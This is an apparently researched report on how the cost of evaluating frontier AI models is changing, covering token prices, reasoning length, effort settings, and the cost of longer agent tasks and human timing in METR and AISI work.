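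A small improvement also counts as a record. If a model answers one more question correctly than its predecessor and costs ten times as much to test, the frontier evaluation cost rises 10-fold, although few users would care about the extra correct answer. This problem grows as scores approach 100%, where chance can decide which model holds the record. Testers then move to harder benchmarks, often with longer tasks, and cost data from the old benchmark leave out the growth caused by that move.

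The average cost of an evaluation rose less than the cost of evaluating the best model. On SWE-bench Verified, the average stayed roughly constant over the period, even though some models came to cost thousands of dollars to test. A leaderboard that covers both cheap and expensive models could therefore have had a steady cost per model while a group testing only the newest ones needed much more money.

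API prices also include the provider's profit or loss. To estimate how far competition had lowered prices, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so providers have little room for a mark-up. On AIME, the cost of reaching a fixed score fell 4.7-fold a year among open-weight models, compared with 11.7-fold overall. On GPQA-Diamond, the rates were closer, at 4.6-fold and 5.3-fold. This comparison is hard to repeat for the frontier evaluation cost because proprietary models hold most of the top scores.

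Roodman and Bye (2026) suggest in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that companies can briefly charge a premium when they are the first to reach a level of performance. Some of the increase at the frontier may therefore be mark-up. Outside testers have to pay it, but developers testing their own models don't, so the range may be a poor guide to how fast developers' costs are rising.

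Long agent tests are the largest omission. The team say their analysis does not cover newer agent benchmarks or tests with very long inputs, which they describe as becoming "prohibitively expensive". One of their examples is ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, on which OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting. SWE-bench Verified is the only agent benchmark of the three, and its cost depends heavily on caching. The team had no historical cache prices for it, so they used current ones.

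According to Hugging Face, the cost of an agent run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard varies by four orders of magnitude across benchmarks, and by three within some of them. That variation is across models and scaffolds, so it doesn't give a yearly growth rate. Records of completed runs also leave out tests that were too expensive to run, such as a $20,000 web test of Claude Opus 4.1 that the leaderboard's team decided against. The cost of agent tests could well be growing faster than the published range of growth rates.

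### Cottier's estimates and the case for testing early

In the 2025 talk on the rising cost of evaluations, Cottier said that the price of a given level of performance was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The range comes from an analysis that Cottier and colleagues published through Epoch AI in March 2025, covering six benchmarks. For each of several older models, they found successively cheaper models that scored at least as well, then fitted a trend to the price per million tokens.

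GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA-Diamond in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 scored 53% and cost $0.12 per million tokens. The listed price fell about 27-fold a year between those two models, while the trend fitted to all six models in the series is a 40-fold fall a year.

The 900-fold rate is less well supported because it is based on four models, released between May and December 2024. It is the steepest trend in the data and covers models that match GPT-4o on GPQA-Diamond. Their price fell about 60-fold over those seven months, from $7.50 to $0.12. Extending the fitted trend to a full year gives roughly 900-fold, but nobody observed a fall of that size. Epoch warned at the time that the fastest drops were also the most recent and might not last.

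These figures are also prices per token, so they leave out how many tokens each model needs. Gundlach and colleagues say this is one reason their estimates are lower, since reasoning models can have cheap tokens and still be expensive to run. They also studied a later period and had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. In its February 2026 article on inference costs, Epoch AI agreed that its earlier analysis wasn't ideal evidence because it didn't account for reasoning models. It also thought the analysis was unusually vulnerable to contamination, where test questions leak into a model's training data. Its newer estimate was "very roughly" a 5- to 10-fold fall per year.

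Cottier's argument for testing a capability while it is still expensive holds even without the faster rates of cost decline. Epoch's article gives the example of a task that costs $50,000 with the first model able to do it. If the cost falls 10-fold a year, the task costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If it falls 5-fold a year, the task would still cost $2,000 after two years. An early test would therefore give a year or two of warning before the capability becomes cheap.

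The argument is weaker if cheap models match expensive ones only on benchmarks. Developers often make small models by *distillation*, training them to imitate a larger model's output. Epoch's article notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Models below a certain size may also be unable to work well as general agents. In that case, dangerous capabilities would spread more slowly than benchmark prices suggest, and evaluators would have longer to find them.

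Cottier forecast that thorough and timely testing would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year. He gave no calculation, but the forecast is plausible. The most expensive run on each of seven Holistic Agent Leaderboard benchmarks adds up to about $7,600. Testing 20 new models a year at that price, with five runs of each benchmark, would cost about $760,000. That total uses 2025 prices and leaves out staff, new tasks and any test longer than those seven.

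### Estimates with data from 2026

Roodman and Bye calculated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks, using models released up to mid-2026. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games such as chess. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) gives the same overall rate for the period since 2023.

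The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. The rate is 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. In one of Roodman and Bye's examples, scoring 75% on GPQA-Diamond cost $0.30 per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for $0.0004 per question. That 725-fold fall works out to about 80-fold a year, which is typical of the early period and much faster than the average.

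Zhu combined 21,024 listed prices with benchmark scores and found that token prices for models of equal ability fell by about half each year. But the models also used more tokens for each task, and the price per completed task stopped falling.

Roodman and Bye's cost per question also includes token use, so token use alone can't explain why they still find a 13-fold fall. The choice of models probably explains part of the difference. Roodman and Bye look for the cheapest model that reaches each score, while Zhu's index covers listed prices across the market. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates also shrank when they included every model, though by much less.

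Zhu's index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those with signs of contamination hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the yearly rate of 0.73 log points by 0.49. So a set of benchmarks can be good enough to rank models and still give an unreliable price trend.

None of these 2026 estimates measures the frontier evaluation cost. An update would be fairly simple for the benchmarks Gundlach and colleagues used, because their data and code are public. It would mean finding each model that has set a record since November 2025 and multiplying its token counts by its prices at release. Even a handful of new record-holders would nearly double the sample.

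### Choosing a rate for a budget

The right rate depends on which model the tester will have to run. Suppose a run on today's best model costs $3,000, and the tester wants to set aside money for the same benchmark in a year's time:

| Model to run next year | Likely change | Budget for one run |
|---|---|---|
| The same proprietary model | little or none | about $3,000 |
| The cheapest model that matches today's best score | 5- to 13-fold fall | $230 to $600 |
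| Whichever model is best by then | 3- to 18-fold rise | $9,000 to $54,000 |

Over two years, the range for the best model widens to between $27,000 and $972,000, too wide to plan with. A tester who has to commit money that far ahead would do better to fix the budget and use fewer models or tasks if prices rise quickly. For a single year, the lower end of the range is a reasonable starting budget for a question-and-answer test, with a reserve that the tester releases only after a pilot on the new model. An agent test needs a larger reserve because the published range is based on so little evidence about agents.

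## Separating token prices from reasoning length

When the bill for a fixed set of questions rises, either the price per token has gone up or the model has generated more tokens. A tester can look up a new model's prices on the day it is released, but has to run the model to find out how many tokens it generates.

In a question-and-answer test, output makes up nearly all of the cost, so the split needs only one line:

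> new bill ÷ old bill = (new price per token ÷ old price per token) × (new tokens per question ÷ old tokens per question)

*OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports each model's average output and its total cost on a fixed set of 200 questions in mathematics, programming and science. As a worked example, the table uses these data to compare OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with its successor, GPT-5.5. Both ran at medium *effort*, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

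| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $15 | $30 | 2.0 |
| Output tokens per question | 3,177 | 4,692 | 1.5 |
| Bill for 200 questions | $9.50 | $28.20 | 3.0 |
| Correct answers | 82% | 86% | |

The price per token doubled and the output grew by about half, so the total cost roughly tripled. Because cost is price multiplied by output length, the logarithm of the cost increase is the sum of the logarithms of the two factors. The logarithm of 2.0 is about 64% of that sum, so on a logarithmic scale the higher price accounts for about 64% of the increase and the longer output for about 36%.

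Dividing the extra $19 into dollar amounts for price and tokens works less well, because the result depends on which change is counted first. If the price increase is counted first, doubling the price of the old output adds about $9.50, and the extra tokens add about $9.10. If the extra tokens are counted first, at the old price, they add only $4.50, and the price increase adds $14.10.

The average also combines subjects with different results. GPT-5.5 wrote twice as much as GPT-5.4 on the mathematics questions but 26% less on the programming questions. Someone running a programming benchmark should therefore have expected the bill to rise by about half, not triple.

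A newer model can also cost less to evaluate because it writes fewer tokens. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had the same output price as Opus 4.6, $25 per million tokens, but wrote 7,481 tokens per question instead of 28,582. This cut the cost of the evaluation from $142.90 to $37.40, while the score fell only from 84.5% to 83%. Differences this large may be less common on other benchmarks, because Du and colleagues chose these questions because models' token counts varied widely on them.

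### The same split for agents

An agent's bill has separate prices for new input, cache storage, cache reads and output. Dividing the change in cost by the change in price still gives the change in token use if all four prices change by the same factor. This happened in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at 2.5 times the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of benchmarks that includes many agent tasks, the cost per task rose from $1.99 to $3.26, a factor of 1.64, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). Dividing 1.64 by 2.5 gives 0.66, so the new model used about a third fewer tokens, weighted by price.

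If the prices change by different factors, the tester can work out what the new model's tokens would have cost at the old prices. Artificial Analysis (2026) did this for Claude Fable 5.1, which had the same input and output prices as Fable 5 but a 75% lower price for cache reads. The cost per task still rose from $3.14 to $3.76, and would have been about $5.16 without the price cut. Heavier token use therefore multiplied the cost by 1.64, and the price cut multiplied it by 0.73.

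### What Artificial Analysis has paid

Artificial Analysis combines each model's results on its suite of benchmarks into one score, the Intelligence Index. By early 2025 it had spent about $5,200 evaluating 12 reasoning models and $2,400 evaluating more than 80 others, according to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*. That is about $430 per reasoning model and at most $30 per model for the others.

Costs varied widely around the $430 average. OpenAI's o1 cost $2,767 to evaluate and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $1,485, so if both are in the total, they make up four-fifths of it. The small reasoning model o1-mini cost $141, not much more than GPT-4o at $109. Evaluating o1 cost 25 times as much as evaluating GPT-4o. o1 produced 8 times as many tokens, and higher token prices account for the remaining factor of about 3.

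Later bills show how poorly the number of output tokens predicts the cost. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* gives three from late 2025, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* gives one from September 2026. The last column divides the whole bill, including input, by the number of output tokens:

| Period | Model | Output tokens | Bill | Bill per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
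| Early 2025 | GPT-4o | 5.5 million | $109 | $20 |
| Early 2025 | o1 | 44 million | $2,767 | $63 |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 81 million | $859 | $11 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 92 million | $1,201 | $13 |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 48 million | $1,498 | $31 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 260 million | $8,708 | $33 |

Claude Opus 4.5 cost the most to evaluate of the three models from late 2025, even though it generated the fewest tokens. In 2026, a price rise alone could double the cost of an evaluation. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports $9,940 for Fable 5 and $4,970 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5's token prices were also exactly double those of Opus 4.8, so the two models must have used about the same number of tokens.

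Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, probably cost more to evaluate than any of these. It generated 275 million output tokens and processed 28.3 billion input tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. At $40 per million tokens, the output cost $11,000. The input would have cost about $5,700 if all of it had come from the cache at $0.20 per million, but some of it was new and cost more, so the total was more than about $16,700.

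Artificial Analysis puts Fable 5.2's cost per task at $26.54. This is an average weighted by each benchmark's share of the Intelligence Index, so multiplying it by the number of tasks would not give the total cost. A benchmark with a few expensive tasks can raise the average considerably while adding little to the total.

### Allowing for changes in the test suite

Much of the increase since early 2025, when the suite had seven benchmarks, comes from harder tests. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA-Diamond because the best models had little room left to improve on it, and added AA-Briefcase, in which agents work through simulated multi-week projects with thousands of source files. In October, it added 70 scientific research tasks for agents and a private test of programming agents (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

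Updates to the suite roughly doubled the cost per task twice in about two months, with no change to the models Artificial Analysis tested. Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task on 1 September. Eight days later, it cost $7.63 at the same token prices, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 per task in that article and $6.24 after the October update, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.

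These overlaps allow a rough correction. The two increases multiply to a factor of about 3.9, and dividing Fable 5.2's $26.54 by that factor gives an estimated $6.80 per task on the suite of 1 September. Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 on that suite, so the new model would account for an increase of about 80%, and the tests for the rest. But the second doubling is based on GPT-6 Astra, and the new tasks may have raised the cost of a wordier model by more. If so, the correction attributes too much of the increase to the new model.

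Comparing models on the same suite avoids this problem. On the current suite, Fable 5.2 costs 4.3 times as much per task as GPT-6 Astra, even though its input and output prices are 20% lower. It generates 5.1 times as many tokens, which is enough to explain nearly all of the difference in cost.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which replaced GPT-6 Astra in November, has the same input and output prices as Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also reports a 60% cut in GPT-6.2 Astra's cache price, to $0.40 per million tokens. The model would cost at most about $5 per task if it used as many tokens as its predecessor, but it could use more, as Fable 5.1 did.

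ARC-AGI, the abstract reasoning test on which OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3, has also changed. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes the latest version, ARC-AGI-3, as a test of how efficiently agents learn unfamiliar interactive environments. The cost of a task on ARC-AGI-3 therefore can't be compared directly with o3's $3,000. A comparison over time would need o3's and the newer model's costs on the same version, along with their scores and effort settings.

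### Why token savings do not lower the frontier bill

Du and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the length of reasoning models' outputs was growing roughly fivefold a year. If token prices stayed the same, the cost of running a fixed set of questions would grow at the same rate, which is within the 3- to 18-fold range that Gundlach and colleagues found for the best models.

Artificial Analysis's token totals grew more slowly than fivefold a year. Fable 5.2's 275 million tokens are about six times o1's 44 million, while fivefold annual growth would have multiplied the total by more than ten over the same period. This is weak evidence of a slowdown because the two models took different tests.

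Newer models can also reach an old score with far fewer tokens. GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's 27% on FrontierMath with 5 million tokens instead of 43 million. However, GPT-5.2 ran at low effort and o4-mini at high effort, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year*, a summary of Epoch AI's article.

Running GPT-5.2 at low effort keeps the saving if a score of 27% is enough, but measuring the most it can do requires higher effort, which can eliminate the saving. Fable 5.1, for example, writes 11 times as many tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest. If the same were true of GPT-5.2, its highest setting would use about 55 million tokens on FrontierMath, more than o4-mini did, and at a higher price per token.

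Price cuts have the same limited effect. Within a month of GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.1 Sol came within one point of its score on the Intelligence Index, at $0.72 per task compared with Astra's $3.26. Almost all of the saving came from token prices, which were a fifth of Astra's. But by November the best model was Fable 5.2, which cost $26.54 per task.

Public rankings encourage testers to choose the highest effort setting. Artificial Analysis's headline comparisons use each model's top setting, although GPT-6 Astra defaults to medium and Claude Opus 5 to high. A developer whose model is near the top has little reason to save tokens if a longer attempt might gain another point.

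### Choosing an effort setting

The last few points are usually the most expensive. GPT-6 Astra's results on the Intelligence Index show how the returns diminish:

| Effort | Output tokens | Score | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10.3 million | 43 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 18.2 million | 52 | 6.6 |
| High | 25.6 million | 55 | 8.0 |
| Xhigh | 32.3 million | 55 | 9.4 |
| Max | 54.3 million | 57 | 19.2 |

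Raising effort from low to medium adds 9 points and uses 8 million more tokens, while raising it from high to max adds 2 points, uses nearly 29 million more tokens, and more than doubles the time.

On OckBench, raising GPT-5.5 from medium to xhigh effort increased its score from 86% to 90% and its cost from $28.20 to $79.60. The extra $51.40 produced 8 more correct answers at about $6.40 each, compared with 16 cents each for the 172 correct answers at medium effort.

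*The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) found the same pattern in every model family it studied that had several effort settings. On GPQA-Diamond, raising GPT-5.5's effort setting from high to xhigh improved accuracy by 0.3 percentage points and used roughly 70% more tokens. In some cases, accuracy fell at higher effort. The study covers 151 combinations of model and benchmark, but it adds less independent evidence than that number suggests because most of its data on proprietary models come from Artificial Analysis.

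Wani and colleagues also found that the benefit of reasoning depends more on the type of task than on its difficulty. Reasoning helped most on tasks where each step builds on the last, such as competition mathematics and programming. It helped much less on tests of knowledge, because longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned.

The results for agents are less encouraging. Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, as Hugging Face reports. They ran each combination of model and benchmark only once, and some of the benchmarks have about 50 tasks. On a benchmark that small, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so chance alone could explain many of the drops. Even if extra effort made no difference, accuracy would fall in about half of the comparisons. The finding is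 therefore better evidence that extra effort achieved little than that it did harm. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may make better use of the extra tokens.

The most expensive setting won't necessarily give the highest score. Someone looking for the limits of a model's ability, for instance to decide whether it is dangerous, should run the top two settings on the same tasks in a pilot. In early September, Fable 5.1 scored 65 at xhigh effort for $2.72 per task and 66 at max effort for $3.76. A safety evaluator might well pay for the extra point, but it would be poor value for most other purposes.

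A tester who wants to know how a model performs for ordinary users should run it at the default effort setting. A tester checking a published score has to use the same setting as the original testers, even if another would be cheaper or better. The setting names are little help in comparing models from different developers, because "high" has no common definition. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort used slightly fewer tokens than Fable 5.1 at low.

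Testers who run a whole benchmark at several settings should report every score. If they report only the highest, that score will tend to be too high, because luck probably contributed to it.

### Tokens from different models are not the same unit

Each developer chooses its models' tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, so the same paragraph may be 1,000 tokens for one model and 1,100 for another. Du and colleagues passed one model's complete OckBench output through several widely used tokenizers, and the counts differed by at most 10%. A difference of that size between two models' token counts may therefore come only from their tokenizers. But tokenizers can't explain why DeepSeek-V4-Flash at its highest effort wrote 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 for almost the same score.

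A new tokenizer can distort the split between token price and output length. Suppose a developer's next model divides the same text into 10% more tokens, and the developer lowers the price per token by about 9% to compensate. The split would show cheaper tokens and longer answers, although neither the text nor the bill had changed. A tester can correct for this in visible text by counting characters or applying one tokenizer to both models' answers. Testers can't do this for hidden reasoning, which makes up most of the output for many models.

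Even with an exact conversion, tokens from different models would not be equivalent, because a large model usually needs more computation per token than a small one and may make more progress on a problem with each. Running DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the 200 OckBench questions cost $4.70, half as much as running GPT-5.4, even though it wrote 26 times as many tokens. Token counts are most useful for explaining why the cost of running one model changed between versions or settings. When choosing between models from different developers, it is more useful to compare the total cost of each run and the score it achieved.

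## Allowing for longer tasks

Even if token prices and reasoning lengths stayed the same, testing frontier agents would become more expensive, because testers have to keep replacing their tasks with longer ones. They can't distinguish between the best models using a test that those models nearly always pass. Longer tasks use more tokens per attempt, and someone has to measure how long a person takes to complete them.

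### How fast the tasks have to lengthen

A model's time horizon gives a rough idea of how long its test tasks should be. The curve that METR fits to find the horizon is logistic:

> chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here *t* is the task's length in human working time (usually the geometric mean of the successful human attempts), *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *k* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 27 hours and *k* is 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 7 hours and 20% of the time on tasks of 108 hours. The fit needs tasks on both sides of the horizon, so a good suite for this model would include some that take a person nearly three working weeks.

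The 27-hour figure comes from Kinniment and colleagues, who reported in November 2026 that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). If that continued, the best horizon would be about 270 hours a year later, and by the same reasoning, the longest tasks in the suite would need to take a person about half a working year.

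Estimates of the growth rate depend on which models and tasks they cover. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision of its task suite from January 2026, gives several:

| Models | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | original 170 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | original 170 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | revised 228 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | revised 228 | 89 days | 17-fold |

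The middle two rows cover the same period and most of the same models, but the revised tasks give noticeably faster growth. The November rate of tenfold a year falls between the last two rows.

Equal growth in the horizon doesn't always mean equal progress, either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for the models than 2-minute tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rose much as METR assumes. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about an hour, so much of the growth between them came from the range where difficulty barely rose. Today's horizons are far above that range, which is a reason to give recent growth rates more weight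 than those that start in 2023.

### The cost of timing people

Longer tasks need longer human attempts, and METR has not been able to time people on most of its longest tasks. In January 2026 its suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them. The original suite had 14 such tasks, 6 of them timed. The lengths of the untimed tasks are estimates. METR (2026) acknowledged in a February progress report that most of the tasks used in its original calculation took people eight hours or less.

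With so few long tasks, estimates for the best models are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a larger factor than a year of growth at the November rate. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the times for its long tasks are more often guesses.

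Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work. That would cost $480,000 at $150 an hour, the rate METR has used to price research labour. METR averages only the successful attempts, so if half the attempts fail after a full 32 hours, a tester would need twice as many attempts and the cost would be $960,000.

Testers pay this cost once per suite and can spread it over every model they evaluate. For 20 models, it comes to between $24,000 and $48,000 per model. However, a suite may not stay useful for long. If the best models' horizons grow tenfold a year, a replacement suite one year later would need 320-hour tasks, and two successful attempts at each of 50 tasks would cost $4.8 million. Each attempt would take eight working weeks, during which those horizons would grow by about 40%.

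Asking experts to estimate the times is much cheaper, and may be good enough for tracking a trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results, including uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

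Measured times therefore matter more for deciding whether a model has passed a particular threshold, say 40 hours, than for following progress from year to year. Even the trend could be wrong if the errors change with task length. For example, ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which the public data can't rule out. Those people would finish faster, so the hard tasks would look too short and the growth in horizons would look too slow.

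Models can't yet take over designing these tests. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same update added more open-ended tasks, which can bring another expense because people may have to grade each attempt.

### How many tokens a longer task needs

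In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *More compute, more capability*, which estimates how token use grows with task length. It compares the fewest tokens any agent had used to complete each task with the time a skilled person would need. It covers 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. In both sets, AISI found that token use grew as a power of task length, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0.

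On the obvious reading, tokens grow as human time raised to that power, so a task ten times as long would need 5 to 10 times as many tokens. But AISI illustrates the law with a steeper rise, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for an hour and billions for a week. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so a thousandfold rise in tokens implies an exponent of log 1,000 ÷ log 60, or about 1.7.

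The exponent may instead apply to tokens, so that human time grows as tokens raised to the power 0.7 to 1.0. Tokens would then grow as human time raised to a power between 1 and 1/0.7 (about 1.4), and a task ten times as long would need 10 to 27 times as many tokens. This reading fits the illustration better. If a one-minute task takes 9,000 tokens, an hour-long task would take up to 3 million, compared with at most 540,000 on the obvious reading.

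AISI doesn't give the fitted equation and credits the exponent to forthcoming work. That work is probably *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, but the paper highlights a different law, in which an agent's success rate rises linearly with the logarithm of its token budget. It therefore remains unclear whether AISI's exponent applies to human time or to compute. Only an exponent of 1 fits both readings. It also matches AISI's statement that the compute needed rises in proportion to human time, so it is the best central assumption for a budget.

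The way scaffolds handle an agent's history may explain part of the confusion. While a scaffold resends the full history at every step, total tokens grow with the square of the number of steps. Once it starts replacing old text with summaries, the growth becomes roughly proportional to the number of steps. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), summarizing began when the history passed 130,000 tokens. If the number of steps is proportional to the time a person would need for the task, the exponent relating tokens to that time would be near 2 for short tasks and near 1 for long ones.

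AISI's figure of billions of tokens for a week's work also looks high compared with its other examples. One is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a computer network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. At that rate, a 40-hour week would need 60 million.

At the same rate as The Last Ones, a 27-hour task would need about 40 million tokens. The table shows what a task at the best model's horizon would need a year later, if that horizon had grown tenfold to 270 hours. The costs use $0.60 per million tokens, roughly the average price across all tokens in the 100-step attempt with caching at Claude Fable 5.2's prices.

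| Exponent on human time | Growth in tokens | Tokens per attempt | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 40 million | $24 |
| 0.7 | 5-fold | 200 million | $120 |
| 1.0 | 10-fold | 400 million | $240 |
| 1.4 | 27-fold | 1.1 billion | $640 |

This is only an illustration. It assumes that next year's models will need as many tokens for a given task as today's, although newer models already solve some tasks with fewer. Even if it is valid to invert the exponent, the 27-fold figure is probably too high, because AISI's data points are widely scattered and inverting a line fitted to scattered data gives too steep a slope.

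The starting point, on the other hand, is low because it comes from the smallest budget that worked, and a typical attempt needs more. A tester who set the token budget at that minimum would stop many attempts that would have succeeded.

### How a model's horizon depends on its budget

The power law compares different tasks, whereas AISI measured how far a single model's horizon rises with more tokens. It used its own cybersecurity tasks and the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the horizon at the frontier from about 2 hours to 14, and one recent model's horizon from around 40 minutes to 4 hours.

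Increasing the budget 20-fold therefore lengthened the horizon 7-fold at the frontier and 6-fold for the other model. These ratios don't show how many tokens a longer task needs. A single model's horizon eventually stops rising because some tasks are beyond it at any budget, whereas the power law uses only tasks that some agent has solved. The 14 hours also can't be compared with METR's 27 hours, which is a 50% horizon on different tasks.

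The token budget also affects how fast progress appears. For models released over the previous year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gained more from the larger budget. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens. If that earlier trend were also 60% steeper at 50 million, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months (4.7 ÷ 1.6), and annual growth would be about 17-fold instead of 6-fold. This conversion is rough because the earlier estimate covers a longer period.

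The 14-hour horizon is uncertain. AISI had earlier kept the cap at 2.5 million tokens partly because, as METR notes, models succeeded too often without it for a horizon to be calculated. At 50 million tokens, the estimate probably depends on the few tasks that the best models still fail.

Still, the effect is large enough that an evaluator who keeps last year's budget is likely to underestimate both the newest model and its lead over the previous one. Raising the budget is expensive. The full evaluation described by Jorgensen and colleagues includes five attempts at each of 107 tasks and allows 50 million tokens per attempt. That is up to 26.75 billion tokens, or about $16,000 at $0.60 per million, compared with about $800 at 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The actual difference would be smaller than 20-fold because agents that succeed early don't use their full budget.

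### Whether agents are getting more expensive per hour of work

If a task would take a person ten times as long and costs an agent ten times as much, the agent's cost per hour of human work stays the same. In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that this hourly cost is probably rising. He calculates it by dividing the cost of reaching a given time horizon by the length of that horizon.

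Ord used a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon rose with the amount spent per task, rather than METR's total spending on each model. METR explained that it runs agents until their performance levels off, and sometimes spends many times more than it needs to get there. That is sensible for finding a model's best performance, but it makes total spending a poor measure of what that performance costs.

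On that chart, each model has a "sweet spot" where its hourly cost is lowest. Beyond it, each extra dollar adds less to the horizon. Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour at its sweet spot but $13 an hour where its curve levelled off. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour, the same as a human software engineer, for two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 reached $350 an hour. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and near the plateau.

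Ord calls this moderate evidence and names several weaknesses. The chart covered few models, and METR seems to have estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the prices of o1, an unusually expensive model. Much of the apparent rise comes from o3 and GPT-5. Some models also gave their answers only at the last moment, which makes it hard to see where their curves level off.

A later reply to Ord used METR's records of individual attempts. It compared the cost of each model's successful attempts at tasks close to its 50% horizon with the cost of human labour. Frontier models cost about 3% as much as people, with no upward trend as horizons grew. Even when the calculation counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of the human price, horizons grew nearly as fast, doubling about every three months.

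The two results differ so much partly because they measure different costs. A model's 50% horizon depends on its results across the whole suite, including successes on tasks much longer than the horizon. The budget in Ord's calculation must cover those long tasks, but Ord divides it by the shorter horizon. In the reply's data, GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours for a median of $1.29, but it needed a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range.

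The reply is the better guide to what successful work costs, but it has two weaknesses. At any given length, the tasks a model completes may be the cheaper ones. Also, most of METR's records give only a total token count, so the calculation had to assume that half the tokens were input and half were output. Agents read far more than they write, so this may well overstate the cost. Neither problem would produce a flat trend unless it happened to offset a real rise.

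Evaluators can use both results. Ord's method comes closer to showing the token budget a test needs to find a model's full horizon, while the reply's method better estimates the cost of an average successful attempt. If evaluators based the token budget on that average, they would cut off the long attempts that raise the horizon. But they would probably set aside far too much money if they multiplied Ord's hourly rates by the number of attempts.

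Setting very low budgets is a particularly poor way to save money. In a February 2026 comment on *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ord estimated by eye that some models' horizons initially grow as the fifth power of spending or faster. At the fifth power, doubling a very small budget would make the horizon 32 times as long.

The dispute matters less to evaluators than to companies deciding whether to replace human labour. Companies care about how the agent's cost compares with a person's, but evaluators pay the agent's full cost either way. At $150 an hour, a person's work on a 27-hour task costs $4,050, so an agent at 3% of that would cost about $120. This is five times the $24 in the projection, which started from the smallest budget that worked. Six attempts at each of 50 such tasks would cost about $36,000.

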